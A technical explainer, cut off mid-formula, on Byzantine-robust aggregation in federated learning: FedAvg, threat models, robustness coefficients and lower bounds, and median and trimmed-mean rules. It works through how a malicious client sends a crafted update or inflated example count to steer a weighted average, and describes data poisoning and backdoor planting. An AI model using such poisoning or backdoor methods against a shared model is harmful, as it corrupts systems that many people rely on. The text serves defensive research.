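# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning and the cost of deploying it

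## Federated averaging and what a Byzantine client can do to it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay where they arose, on people's phones or inside separate institutions. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server, which averages the changes from many clients into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Avent, Kairouz and colleagues reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that Google and Apple were using the method in their phone keyboards, and that others had proposed it for reinsurance, drug discovery and health records.

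In federated averaging, the server cannot inspect the data behind a client's contribution, so it accepts each contribution unchecked, and a single client can move the average anywhere by sending a false one. Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with an estimate, such as the median, that a minority of false contributions can move only a limited distance. The usual objection is that this changes the learning algorithm, which is expensive to do in a running system.

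### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks its clients. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a production system for Android phones, which check in when idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Tens of thousands may check in within a given time window, and the server typically selects a few hundred. It sends each one the current model, a vector $w$ of $d$ parameters, and instructions for training.

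Client $i$ then trains on its own $s_i$ examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), moves its copy of the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats, often passing through its data several times. It ends with a local model $w_i$. Its update is the difference $u_i = w_i - w$, which it sends to the server along with the count $s_i$. The server computes

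$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\sum_i s_i u_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where the sums run over the clients in the round, and the next round starts from $w_{\text{new}}$. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. A client with twice as many examples counts twice as much. Phones that lose their connection or report late simply drop out of the sum, and if too few report, the server abandons the round.

Clients take several local steps to save communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. If every client took a single step on all of its data, FedAvg would be ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines. With more local work, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with that kind of synchronised training. Averaging separately trained neural networks doesn't work in general. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters,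 the result was poor. When both networks started from the same parameters and trained on different sets of 600 images, the average had a clearly lower error over the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg always starts its clients from a shared $w$, as in the second experiment, so averaging can work provided the clients really do the training. Their paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates as a practical problem for deployed systems, but leaves them out of its scope.

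The server receives a vector and a count from each client, never the raw data, but the vector can still reveal a good deal. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that a language model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed. Engineers treat individual updates as sensitive for this reason. The Android system keeps them only in memory and writes nothing to storage until it has added them up. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system that does collect individual updates in a central database, and acknowledges that storing them raises the risk from an attack on the data centre.

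Secure aggregation removes this exposure with a cryptographic protocol in which clients add random masks to their updates. The masks cancel in the total, so the server learns only the sum. Privacy then conflicts with robustness, because most robust rules need to compare the individual updates that the protocol hides.

With or without secure aggregation, the server has no evidence that an update came from training. To check, it would have to repeat the client's computation, which requires the client's data. The client also reports the count $s_i$, and the server has no evidence for that either.

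The threat from a Byzantine client depends on who the clients are. Cross-device federated learning runs on phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there are between a million and ten billion of them, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in a round. The server has no lasting identifier for a device, and any one device will probably take part only once in training a given model. Cross-silo federated learning joins organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually no more than a hundred of them (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). The server can identify each organisation, and nearly all of them take part in every round, so a corrupt member has a large weight in the average and can exploit it repeatedly.

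In both settings, honest clients send different updates even without an attack, because their data differ. For example, some people favour certain emoji, and parked cars have snow on them only in some places. This variation is called heterogeneity. Because of it, an update far from the rest may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

### The Byzantine client

The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, but "the traitors may do anything they wish". Similarly, a Byzantine client in federated learning is one that may send any vector.

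"The Byzantine Generals Problem" is best known for showing that, with plain unsigned messages, the generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. This threshold arises because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. It does not carry over to federated learning, because in FedAvg a single server receives every update and decides alone. Lamport and colleagues also set a second condition, which does carry over, that a small number of traitors must not cause the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan. They found this hard to formalise because it requires defining a bad plan, so they illustrated it with a majority vote. A few traitors can swing the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither outcome is really bad. Much of the theory of robust aggregation is an attempt to formalise the same idea for vectors,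 so that the damage is small when honest clients send similar updates and may grow as their updates diverge.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) set out the threat model that has become the usual starting point. The server is honest and applies its aggregation rule correctly. Of the $n$ clients in a round, at most $f$ are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. The Byzantine clients can collude, and they know the rule and all the other clients' updates before they choose their own. The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of Byzantine failure, along with deliberate attacks.

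The Byzantine threat model assumes that the attacker knows the current model and every other client's update. An attacker can easily get the model, since the server sends it to every client it selects, but would probably have to estimate the other updates from similar data. The threat model grants this knowledge anyway because a guarantee proved against the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones. However, a rule that fails against an all-knowing attacker may still work well against the attackers it meets in practice.

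The number $f$ counts the Byzantine clients in a single round, not in the whole population. If an attacker controls 1% of a large population of phones and the server draws 300 at random, a round contains three of the attacker's phones on average, and about one round in twenty contains none. A consortium of ten hospitals with one corrupt member has $f = 1$ and $n = 10$ whenever all ten take part.

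In update poisoning, an attacker who controls the client's software skips the training and sends any vector it likes. In data poisoning, the attacker controls only the data, for instance by mislabelling images or typing planted phrases into unmodified phones, and the honest software computes the update from those data. Because data poisoning still produces an update, a rule that withstands any $f$ vectors also withstands $f$ poisoned datasets. It is less clear whether data poisoning is much weaker. Avent and colleagues conjectured that update poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal statement. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, then proved that every attack by false gradients can be reduced to an attack by false data in personalised federated learning (where clients end up with models of their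 own), under certain guarantees that the system learns well from honest data. FedAvg trains one shared model, so the theorem does not settle the question for FedAvg, but it does weaken the objection that the Byzantine model is unrealistic. A data poisoner might also reach far more devices, since tampering with data takes less access than tampering with software.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to degrade the whole model, so that it loses accuracy everywhere or never converges, while others want to plant a backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) defines the backdoor attacker's goal as a model that is accurate on both its main task and a subtask the attacker chooses, and that remains so for several rounds after the attack. The standard example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and classifies everything else correctly. An operator who monitors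 overall accuracy will notice a degraded model fairly soon but may never notice a backdoor.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes two ways to plant a backdoor. Malicious clients can submit backdoored updates over many rounds, or they can wait until the model has nearly converged and then try to replace it in one large step. The paper describes the second approach as less realistic and notes that a backdoor from a single client tends to fade as later training rounds overwrite it.

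Research on Byzantine robustness mostly addresses degradation, because its theorems bound how far the server's output can differ from what the honest clients would have produced. A backdoor may need only a small shift in that output in a well-chosen direction, and Avent and colleagues found that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against backdoors.

### Why no weighted average withstands even one

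FedAvg belongs to a larger class of rules that multiply each update by a fixed weight and add up the results:

$$F(u_1, \dots, u_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0.$$

In FedAvg the weight $\lambda_i$ is client $i$'s share of the examples. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no rule in this class tolerates a single Byzantine client, and the proof takes one line. Let $U$ be any vector that the attacker would like the server to output, and let client $n$ be the Byzantine one. It sends

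$$u_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i u_i\Big).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the honest terms, the honest terms cancel and leave $U$. This holds for any number of honest clients, any dimension $d$, and any level of agreement among the honest clients.

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten clients with equal weights. Nine honest clients each send 1. The attacker wants the server to output −1, so it sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19, and the mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1. The model moves as far backwards as the honest clients tried to move it forwards. If the attacker does this every round, training runs in reverse. To make the mean 1,000 instead, the attacker would send 9,991.

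The attack depends little on the full knowledge assumed in the threat model. An attacker who guessed that the honest updates add up to 9, when they actually add up to 9.5, would still drag the mean to −0.95. Adding honest clients also does little to prevent the attack. With 299 of them, the attacker has to send −599 instead of −19, which is more conspicuous, but weighted averaging does not filter out or limit extreme values.

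FedAvg weights each update by the number of examples the client reports, so an attacker may not need a conspicuous update. Suppose nine honest clients each have 100 examples and send an update of 1, while the attacker claims to have 8,100 examples. The attacker's weight is then 0.9, and an update of about −1.22 is enough to bring the mean to −1. If the server caps the weights so that all ten clients count equally, the attacker can still bring the mean to −1, but it has to send −19.

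The proof also shows that a robust rule cannot be linear, because the influence of each update has to depend on the others. The server could defeat the attack by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would have to know which client to exclude, and fixed weights cannot depend on what the clients send. The median is nonlinear, and for the ten numbers above it is 1 whatever the tenth client sends. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same paper, is also nonlinear. It outputs the one update closest to its nearest neighbours.

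Nine identical honest updates make the median look better than it is, though. Real honest updates vary, and an attacker can disguise a harmful update as part of that variation. Engineers have also built compression, differential privacy and secure aggregation for federated learning around sums and means, and a median is neither. The remaining questions are how far a better rule can limit the damage from $f$ Byzantine clients when the honest ones disagree, and what must be changed or given up to use such a rule in a system designed to compute sums.

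## What a robustness guarantee promises

When honest clients disagree, every aggregation rule makes some error, and a robustness guarantee bounds that error. Researchers have defined this bound in several ways. The recent definitions are more useful because they lead to a theorem about the trained model, although the theorem covers less than the word "robust" suggests.

### Definitions of robustness

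In statistics, an estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the inputs that someone has to corrupt to move the output arbitrarily far (Donoho and Huber, *The Notion of Breakdown Point*, 1983). The mean of ten numbers has a breakdown point of 1/10, and the median has one of 1/2.

A high breakdown point rules out only unlimited damage. Suppose ten clients, four of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter. The six honest clients send −2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, which average 1. If the Byzantine clients all send −100, the median of the ten numbers is −0.5. The median hasn't broken down, since even lower values from the attackers would leave it at −0.5, but the model still moves in the wrong direction. A rule that always returned zero would never break down either, but the model would never learn.

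Blanchard and colleagues wanted a condition that kept training on course. They assumed that the honest clients' gradients are independent random estimates of one true gradient $g$, all from the same distribution. In their definition, a rule $F$ is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90°, if its output satisfies

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0$$

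whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send. In words, the output must on average have a positive component along the true gradient, so that a small step lowers the model's error. If the expected output lies within a distance $r < \|g\|$ of $g$, the inequality holds with $\sin\alpha = r/\|g\|$. The definition also has a technical part, which limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of the moments of an honest gradient. Without it, an attacker could cause occasional enormous steps that cancel out on average.

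Unlike the breakdown point, this definition takes direction into account, but it ignores heterogeneity because it assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution. It is also hard to satisfy. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires the random error in an honest gradient to be small compared with the gradient itself. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, the error must be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails unless clients average over larger and larger batches of examples.

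Later definitions do not involve probability. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses a condition called $(f, \lambda)$-resilient averaging, which requires the distance between the output and the average of the honest updates to be at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between any two honest updates. This bound holds for any vectors, however different, but a single unusual honest client can make the largest distance big and the guarantee loose.

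Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the largest distance with the variance. A rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The set $S$ stands for the honest clients. Because the server doesn't know who they are, the inequality has to hold for every possible choice. The left side is the squared error of the rule and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, so a rule with $\kappa = 1/4$ is never more than half a standard deviation from the honest average. If all the honest clients agree, the rule must return exactly what they sent.

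The variance of the values honest clients send can be much smaller than the largest squared distance between any two of them. If fifteen of sixteen honest clients send 0 and one sends 1, the largest squared distance is 1, while the variance is 15/256, about seventeen times smaller.

One weakness remains. A rule that satisfies the inequality for $\kappa = 2$ also satisfies it for $\kappa = 3$, so a published $\kappa$ may reflect a loose proof instead of a poor rule, and comparing two rules by their published values can mislead. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define the robustness coefficient as the smallest value that works:

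$$\kappa^\star(F) \;=\; \sup_{u_1,\dots,u_n,\;S}\; \frac{\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2}.$$

The supremum runs over all inputs and all sets $S$ of $n-f$ clients. If the clients in $S$ all agree and the rule returns their common value, the ratio is 0/0, which is defined as minus infinity so that it doesn't affect the supremum. Each rule therefore has a single coefficient, which is infinite for the mean.

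$\kappa^\star$ is hard to calculate exactly. Any single example of inputs gives a lower bound, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers all inputs, and the two bounds rarely match. For Krum with 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, Bareilles and colleagues show that the coefficient is between 1.3 and 7.8. They leave the exact values for the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) as an open problem. They also say they are the first to prove that Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, is robust. That is true under their definition of robustness, but the 2022 paper had already proved a slightly altered Multi-Krum resilient in the $(f, \lambda)$ sense for any $f < n/2$.

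### Why every rule makes some error

No aggregation rule can have a robustness coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* uses only a single set of inputs that is consistent with two different choices of which inputs are honest.

Take $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, and suppose sixteen clients send 0 and four send 1. Perhaps the sixteen are honest and the four are Byzantine. Then the honest updates have no variance, and a robust rule must return exactly 0. But perhaps the four clients that sent 1 are honest, along with twelve of the others, and the Byzantine clients are four of those that sent 0. The honest average is then 4/16 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again, with a squared error of 0.0625. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives 1/3, which is $f/(n-2f)$. With general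 $n$ and $f$, the same calculation gives

$$\kappa^\star \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2}{\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}} \;=\; \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

An error of 1/3 in these units is about 0.58 standard deviations of the honest updates. The argument requires only that honest clients may disagree and that the server can't tell an unusual honest client from an attacker, so it holds for any number of parameters, any amount of server computing power and any aggregation rule.

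The bound rises slowly at first and then very fast. With 20 clients it is 0.06 for one Byzantine client, 0.33 for four, 1.17 for seven and 4.5 for nine. Suppose that, with nine Byzantine clients, eleven clients send 0 and nine send 1. The rule must return 0 because the eleven that sent 0 may be the honest ones. But if the nine that sent 1 are honest, nine of the eleven zeros came from attackers, and the honest average is 9/11, or 0.82. At $f = 10$ the denominator is zero and no finite coefficient exists.

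The trimmed mean is within a constant factor of this lower bound as long as $f$ stays clearly below half of $n$. Krum and the two medians are not, because their coefficients stay above 1/3 no matter how small the fraction of Byzantine clients is.

### From one round to a trained model

A bound on the error in a single round is only useful if the errors don't build up over thousands of rounds. Allouah and colleagues show that they don't for an algorithm simpler than FedAvg, in which every client takes part in every round and each honest client sends the exact gradient of its loss (the model's error on that client's data).

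Let $J(w)$ be the average loss of the honest clients and $R_t$ the rule's output in round $t$. The server sets $w_t = w_{t-1} - R_t/L$. The proof assumes that the gradient of $J$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. It also assumes that the honest gradients have variance at most $G^2$ at every model, where $G^2$ measures heterogeneity.

By the definition of $(f, \kappa)$-robustness, the rule's error in any round is then at most

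$$\|R_t - \nabla J(w_{t-1})\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2.$$

The limit on curvature gives the effect of that error on the loss:

$$J(w_t) \;\le\; J(w_{t-1}) - \frac{1}{2L}\Big(\|\nabla J(w_{t-1})\|^2 - \|R_t - \nabla J(w_{t-1})\|^2\Big).$$

The loss falls whenever the true gradient is longer than the aggregation rule's error. Early in training the gradient is usually long, so attackers can slow progress but can't stop it. Once the gradient has shrunk to about $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$, they may be able to cancel it completely.

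Combining the two inequalities and averaging over $T$ rounds makes the intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla J(w_{t-1})\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2 + \frac{2L\,(J(w_0)-J^\star)}{T},$$

where $J^\star$ is the lowest possible loss. The last term vanishes as training goes on, as it does without any attackers. The term $\kappa G^2$ stays. It grows linearly with the robustness coefficient and with the spread of the honest updates, so halving either one halves the final error. If all honest clients have the same gradients, $G$ is zero and the attackers cannot leave any lasting error, provided $\kappa$ is finite. Otherwise some error is unavoidable, because the two-stories argument applies to whole training runs as well as to single rounds.

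The inequality bounds an average over all the models that training produces, so at least one of them has a gradient small enough to satisfy the bound. That model need not be the last, and the server cannot identify it directly because it has access only to $R_t$, not the true gradient. Allouah and colleagues have the server keep the model from the round in which $R_t$ was shortest, which weakens the bound by a constant factor.

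Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved a similar theorem for FedAvg, with its local steps and sampled clients but with a robust rule in place of the mean. The error that remains after long training is at most

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + 6G^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of local steps and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that comes from using random examples instead of the full dataset. The error is again linear in $\kappa$. Extra local steps average out some of the random noise in which an attacker could hide, provided that the steps are small enough to keep the clients' models from drifting apart. The theorem is consistent with their image-classification tests, in which raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

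The constants are too large for the formula to predict anything about a particular system. With $\kappa = 1/3$, the heterogeneity term alone is $330\,G^2$, which allows a gradient about eighteen times as long as the typical difference between honest clients. The theorem is much more useful for identifying what makes the error grow or shrink than for estimating its size.

### What the theorem leaves out

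These definitions compare the rule's output with the honest average, and a rule can come close to that average without identifying the attackers. The coordinate-wise median, for instance, may take each parameter from a different client. Rules that discard whole updates can discard honest ones, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* acknowledges that filtering outliers may remove minority perspectives. An operator who wants to ban malicious clients needs other evidence against them.

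The theorem also gives little protection against backdoors. It limits the gradient of $J$, the loss on the honest clients' data. If few honest clients have pictures of green cars, a model that labels green cars as birds may have almost the same $J$ as one that labels them correctly, and both can satisfy the inequality. A large neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the honest data about equally well, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. A robust rule may still make a backdoor harder to plant by limiting how far each round can move the model, but whether it does so in practice has to be tested experimentally.

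The theorem also does not give an accuracy figure. A small gradient means that the loss is nearly flat around the model's current parameters. For a neural network, that point could be a good solution, a poor one or a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions.

*Fixing by Mixing* reports an experiment that tests how well the coefficient predicts accuracy. Seventeen clients with very different data, four of them Byzantine, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98% accuracy. With the trimmed mean, whose coefficient has nearly the best possible order, accuracy fell to 27% under the worst of five attacks. When the server first replaced each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, the worst result rose to 79%, although this step doesn't improve the order of the trimmed mean's coefficient. The drop to 27% is consistent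 with the theorem, since strong heterogeneity makes $G$ large. But the improvement to 79% shows that two procedures with similar guarantees can perform very differently. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analysing average cases instead of worst cases might explain the gap.

### Why attackers must be a minority

All of these theorems assume $f < n/2$. Suppose instead that ten of twenty clients are honest and ten are Byzantine, and that one group sends 1 and the other sends −1. The server receives the same inputs whichever group is honest, so it must return the same number in both cases. The honest mean is 1 in one case and −1 in the other, so that number is wrong by at least 1 in at least one of them. The honest clients all send the same value, so their variance is zero and no finite $\kappa$ can bound the error.

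A Byzantine majority makes the problem worse. If 14 of 20 clients are attackers, six can follow the honest procedure on data with false labels, and another six can do the same with different false labels. The server then receives updates from three groups of six that all behave like honest clients. More rounds of updates don't help, because the attackers can keep imitating honest clients throughout training.

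The one-half limit applies to each round separately, which matters when the server samples its clients. If a tenth of all clients are Byzantine and the server picks one client per round, the chance of picking no Byzantine clients in 50 rounds is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Larger samples are safer, but the rule still has to withstand the worst round of the run. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* describes an experiment with 150 clients, 15 of them Byzantine, over 500 rounds. According to its formula, the server had to sample at least 26 clients per round to have a 99% chance that no round exceeded the limit. The experimenters set the rule to tolerate 11 Byzantine clients among them, although a typical round would contain only two or three.

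That safety margin weakens the guarantee. The ratio $f/(n-2f)$ is 0.125 for 15 attackers among 150 clients, but 2.75 for 11 among 26, which is 22 times as large. The server can shrink the margin by sampling more clients, but this requires more communication. In a separate test with 30 Byzantine clients out of 150, training failed whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 per round.

The symmetry argument assumes that the server has no information except the updates and must return a single answer. Dropping either assumption removes the one-half limit.

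Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, which they call the root dataset. In each round the server trains on it just as a client would and obtains its own update $u_0$. It then gives every client a trust score,

$$c_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle u_i, u_0\rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_0\|}\right),$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $u_0$, so that an attacker gains nothing by sending a very long vector. It then takes the average, weighted by the trust scores:

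$$u = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

In the example with ten clients on each side, suppose the root dataset gives $u_0 = 0.8$. The clients that sent 1 get a score of 1 and those that sent −1 get a score of 0, so the server returns 0.8. It would return 0.8 even if nineteen of the twenty clients had sent −1, because it scores each client against the clean root data rather than against the majority.

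Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works with fewer than 100 root examples. On one version of the handwritten digits task, when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, the model's error rate was 4%, the same as for FedAvg with no attack. An attack designed against Krum raised its error rate from 10% to 90%. The researchers who designed FLTrust also designed the attacks against it, and an outside attacker might find better ones.

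FLTrust replaces the assumption about the number of attackers with one about the root data. Cao and colleagues found that it works well if the root data don't differ too much from the clients' data as a whole. Otherwise, the server may give the wrong updates more weight, and an honest client whose update points more than 90° away from the server's gets none. A hospital consortium could probably agree on a hundred representative scans. Clean, representative examples of the private messages people type on their phones are harder to get, and avoiding the collection of such messages was a reason to use federated learning.

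In LiD-FL (2025), the server keeps a list of candidate models instead of a single one, and the guarantee is only that at least one of them is good. In the ten-against-ten example, the server could return both 1 and −1, one of which would be right. The list has to grow as the honest share shrinks. When six of 20 clients are honest, the attackers can imitate two more groups of six, so the list needs at least three entries to be certain to include the honest answer. The operator still has to choose one of the models, and the clients' updates can't show which is good. The operator might test them on a few clean examples, which requires the same kind of trusted data as FLTrust, but only once, after training.

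## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules need no trusted data and treat each of the model's $d$ parameters separately. For parameter $k$, the server takes the $k$-th entry of every update and sorts the resulting $n$ numbers. The coordinate-wise median is the middle number, or the average of the two middle ones when $n$ is even. The trimmed mean discards the $\hat f$ smallest and the $\hat f$ largest numbers and averages the rest:

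$$\big[\mathrm{TM}_{\hat f}(u_1,\dots,u_n)\big]_k = \frac{1}{n-2\hat f}\sum_{j=\hat f+1}^{n-\hat f} u_{(j),k},$$

where $u_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest entry for parameter $k$. The operator chooses $\hat f$, usually as a cautious guess at $f$. Setting $\hat f = 0$ gives the ordinary mean. At the largest possible $\hat f$ only one or two numbers remain, and the trimmed mean is the median. With four clients, trimming a single value at each end already gives the median, which is why *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found almost identical results for the two rules.

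Suppose four honest clients send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.9), and a Byzantine client sends (−50, 60). The honest clients' average is (1.025, 1.95).

| Rule | Output | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−9.18, 13.56) | 15.5 |
| Median | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean, $\hat f = 1$ | (0.97, 2.0) | 0.08 |

However extreme the attacker's value in the first coordinate is, it can do no more than rank lowest or highest. The median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean 0.97 if it ranks lowest, and both are 1.1 if it ranks highest.

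The same reasoning works for any number of clients, provided $\hat f \ge f$. A Byzantine value larger than every honest value must be among the $f$ largest, so the server discards it. The server likewise discards any Byzantine value smaller than every honest value. The remaining values all lie between the smallest and largest honest values. The median also lies in this range whenever $f < n/2$.

Both rules also weight every client equally, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to have 8,100 examples. The drawback is that an honest client with a lot of data has no more influence than one with very little.

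### Error rates when clients share one distribution

An output between the smallest and largest honest values could still be a poor estimate. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked out how large the error can be, assuming that every honest client's $s$ examples come independently from the same distribution. In their algorithm, each client sends the gradient over all its data, and the server takes one step using the median or the trimmed mean of these gradients. This is gradient descent, without FedAvg's multiple local steps.

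They measure the error against $w^\star$, the model with the lowest expected loss on new data from that distribution. Their bound therefore includes the error that comes from having finitely many examples, which a comparison with the honest clients' average leaves out. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, they prove that with high probability

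$$\|w_T-w^\star\| \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\Big)^{T}\|w_0-w^\star\| + \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta .$$

Here $L$ again limits how fast the gradient changes. The effect of the starting point shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds $T$. What remains is proportional to $\Delta$, the error in the server's estimate of the gradient. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension $d$, the bounds are

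$$\Delta_{\text{median}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{f/n}{\sqrt s}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}+\frac{1}{s}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{trimmed}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\hat f/n}{\sqrt s}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}} .$$

If $\hat f$ is at most a fixed multiple of $f$, the trimmed mean's bound has $f/n$ in it as well.

The attackers contribute $(f/n)/\sqrt s$ to the error. An honest gradient averages $s$ examples, so its random error is about $1/\sqrt s$, and the attackers can shift the median by a fraction of that error. Suppose many clients take part, the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution, and the attackers all send very low values. If 10% of the clients are attackers, the overall median falls at the point with 40/90 of the honest values below it, which is 0.14 standard deviations under the honest mean. The shift is 0.32 standard deviations with 20% attackers and 0.97 with 40%. It is close to proportional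 to $f/n$ when $f/n$ is small and grows faster as the attackers approach half of the clients.

The term $1/\sqrt{sn}$ is the ordinary sampling error of a model trained on $sn$ examples, which is present even without attackers. It exceeds the attackers' term when $f/n$ is below about $1/\sqrt n$. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) concludes that up to this threshold, robustness does not increase the order of the error. The threshold is roughly ten attackers for 100 clients and roughly a hundred for 10,000 clients.

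The extra $1/s$ for the median comes from skewness. The median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and adding clients doesn't remove the difference. If the gradient on a single example follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail, the average over $s$ examples is less skewed, but its median is still about $1 - 1/(3s)$. With ten examples per client, the server's median approaches about 0.967 instead of 1 as the number of clients grows. This bias exceeds the sampling error once $n$ is more than about $9s$, so it could matter for a few hundred phones with a dozen examples each, but it is negligible for ten hospitals with thousands of scans each. The trimmed mean avoids a separate term because it averages most of the values when $\hat f/n$ is small, and the bias from trimming shrinks along with $\hat f/n$.

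### Why the first two terms are unavoidable

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They take the simplest possible learning task, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, and make each client Byzantine with probability $f/n$. Any algorithm whatsoever then has a constant probability of an error of order

$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt s}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{sn}} .$$

The square-root term is the standard statistical limit on how accurately $d$ numbers can be estimated from $sn$ examples. The attackers' term comes from comparing two situations that the server cannot distinguish. A similar argument shows that every rule's robustness coefficient is at least $\kappa^\star$.

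Suppose the true mean of one parameter could be either of two values that are 0.28 standard deviations of an honest gradient apart. The bell curves for the two cases overlap almost completely. If 10% of the clients are Byzantine, they can send values that make up the difference between the curves, so that the server receives the same mixture whichever mean is true. The server's estimate is then off by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of the two cases, which equals the median's worst shift in the example above. For normally distributed values of a single parameter and a large number of clients, no rule has a smaller worst-case shift than the median.

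This result depends on the normal distribution. When honest clients can send anything, the general lower limit on $\kappa^\star$ implies a worst-case error of at least $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ standard deviations, or 0.35 when a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. The limit is higher because honest clients may then form two separate clumps, which a normal distribution rules out. Averages over many examples tend to look normal, so the smaller error is plausible when clients share one distribution and each has many examples. Clients with different kinds of data can form clumps no matter how much data each has.

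### The assumptions behind the theorems

For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that single-example gradients have variance at most $V^2$ and that the absolute skewness of each entry, $\mathbb E|X-\mu|^3/\mathrm{Var}(X)^{3/2}$, is at most some constant $S$. For the trimmed mean, they make the stronger assumption that each entry is sub-exponential, which means that large values become rare at least exponentially fast and that all moments are finite. An attacker's values can survive trimming if they lie among the most extreme honest values, so the theorem has to assume that those honest values are not very extreme.

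To show that the assumptions are reasonable, Yin and colleagues check them for linear regression with random ±1 features, where the skewness stays below 480 for any number of parameters. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues call both assumptions hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice, and they propose other rules that need only a limit on the covariance.

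The median's theorem has another condition that restricts it far more:

$$\frac{f}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ell}{n-f}}+0.47\,\frac{S}{\sqrt s} \;<\; \frac12 ,$$

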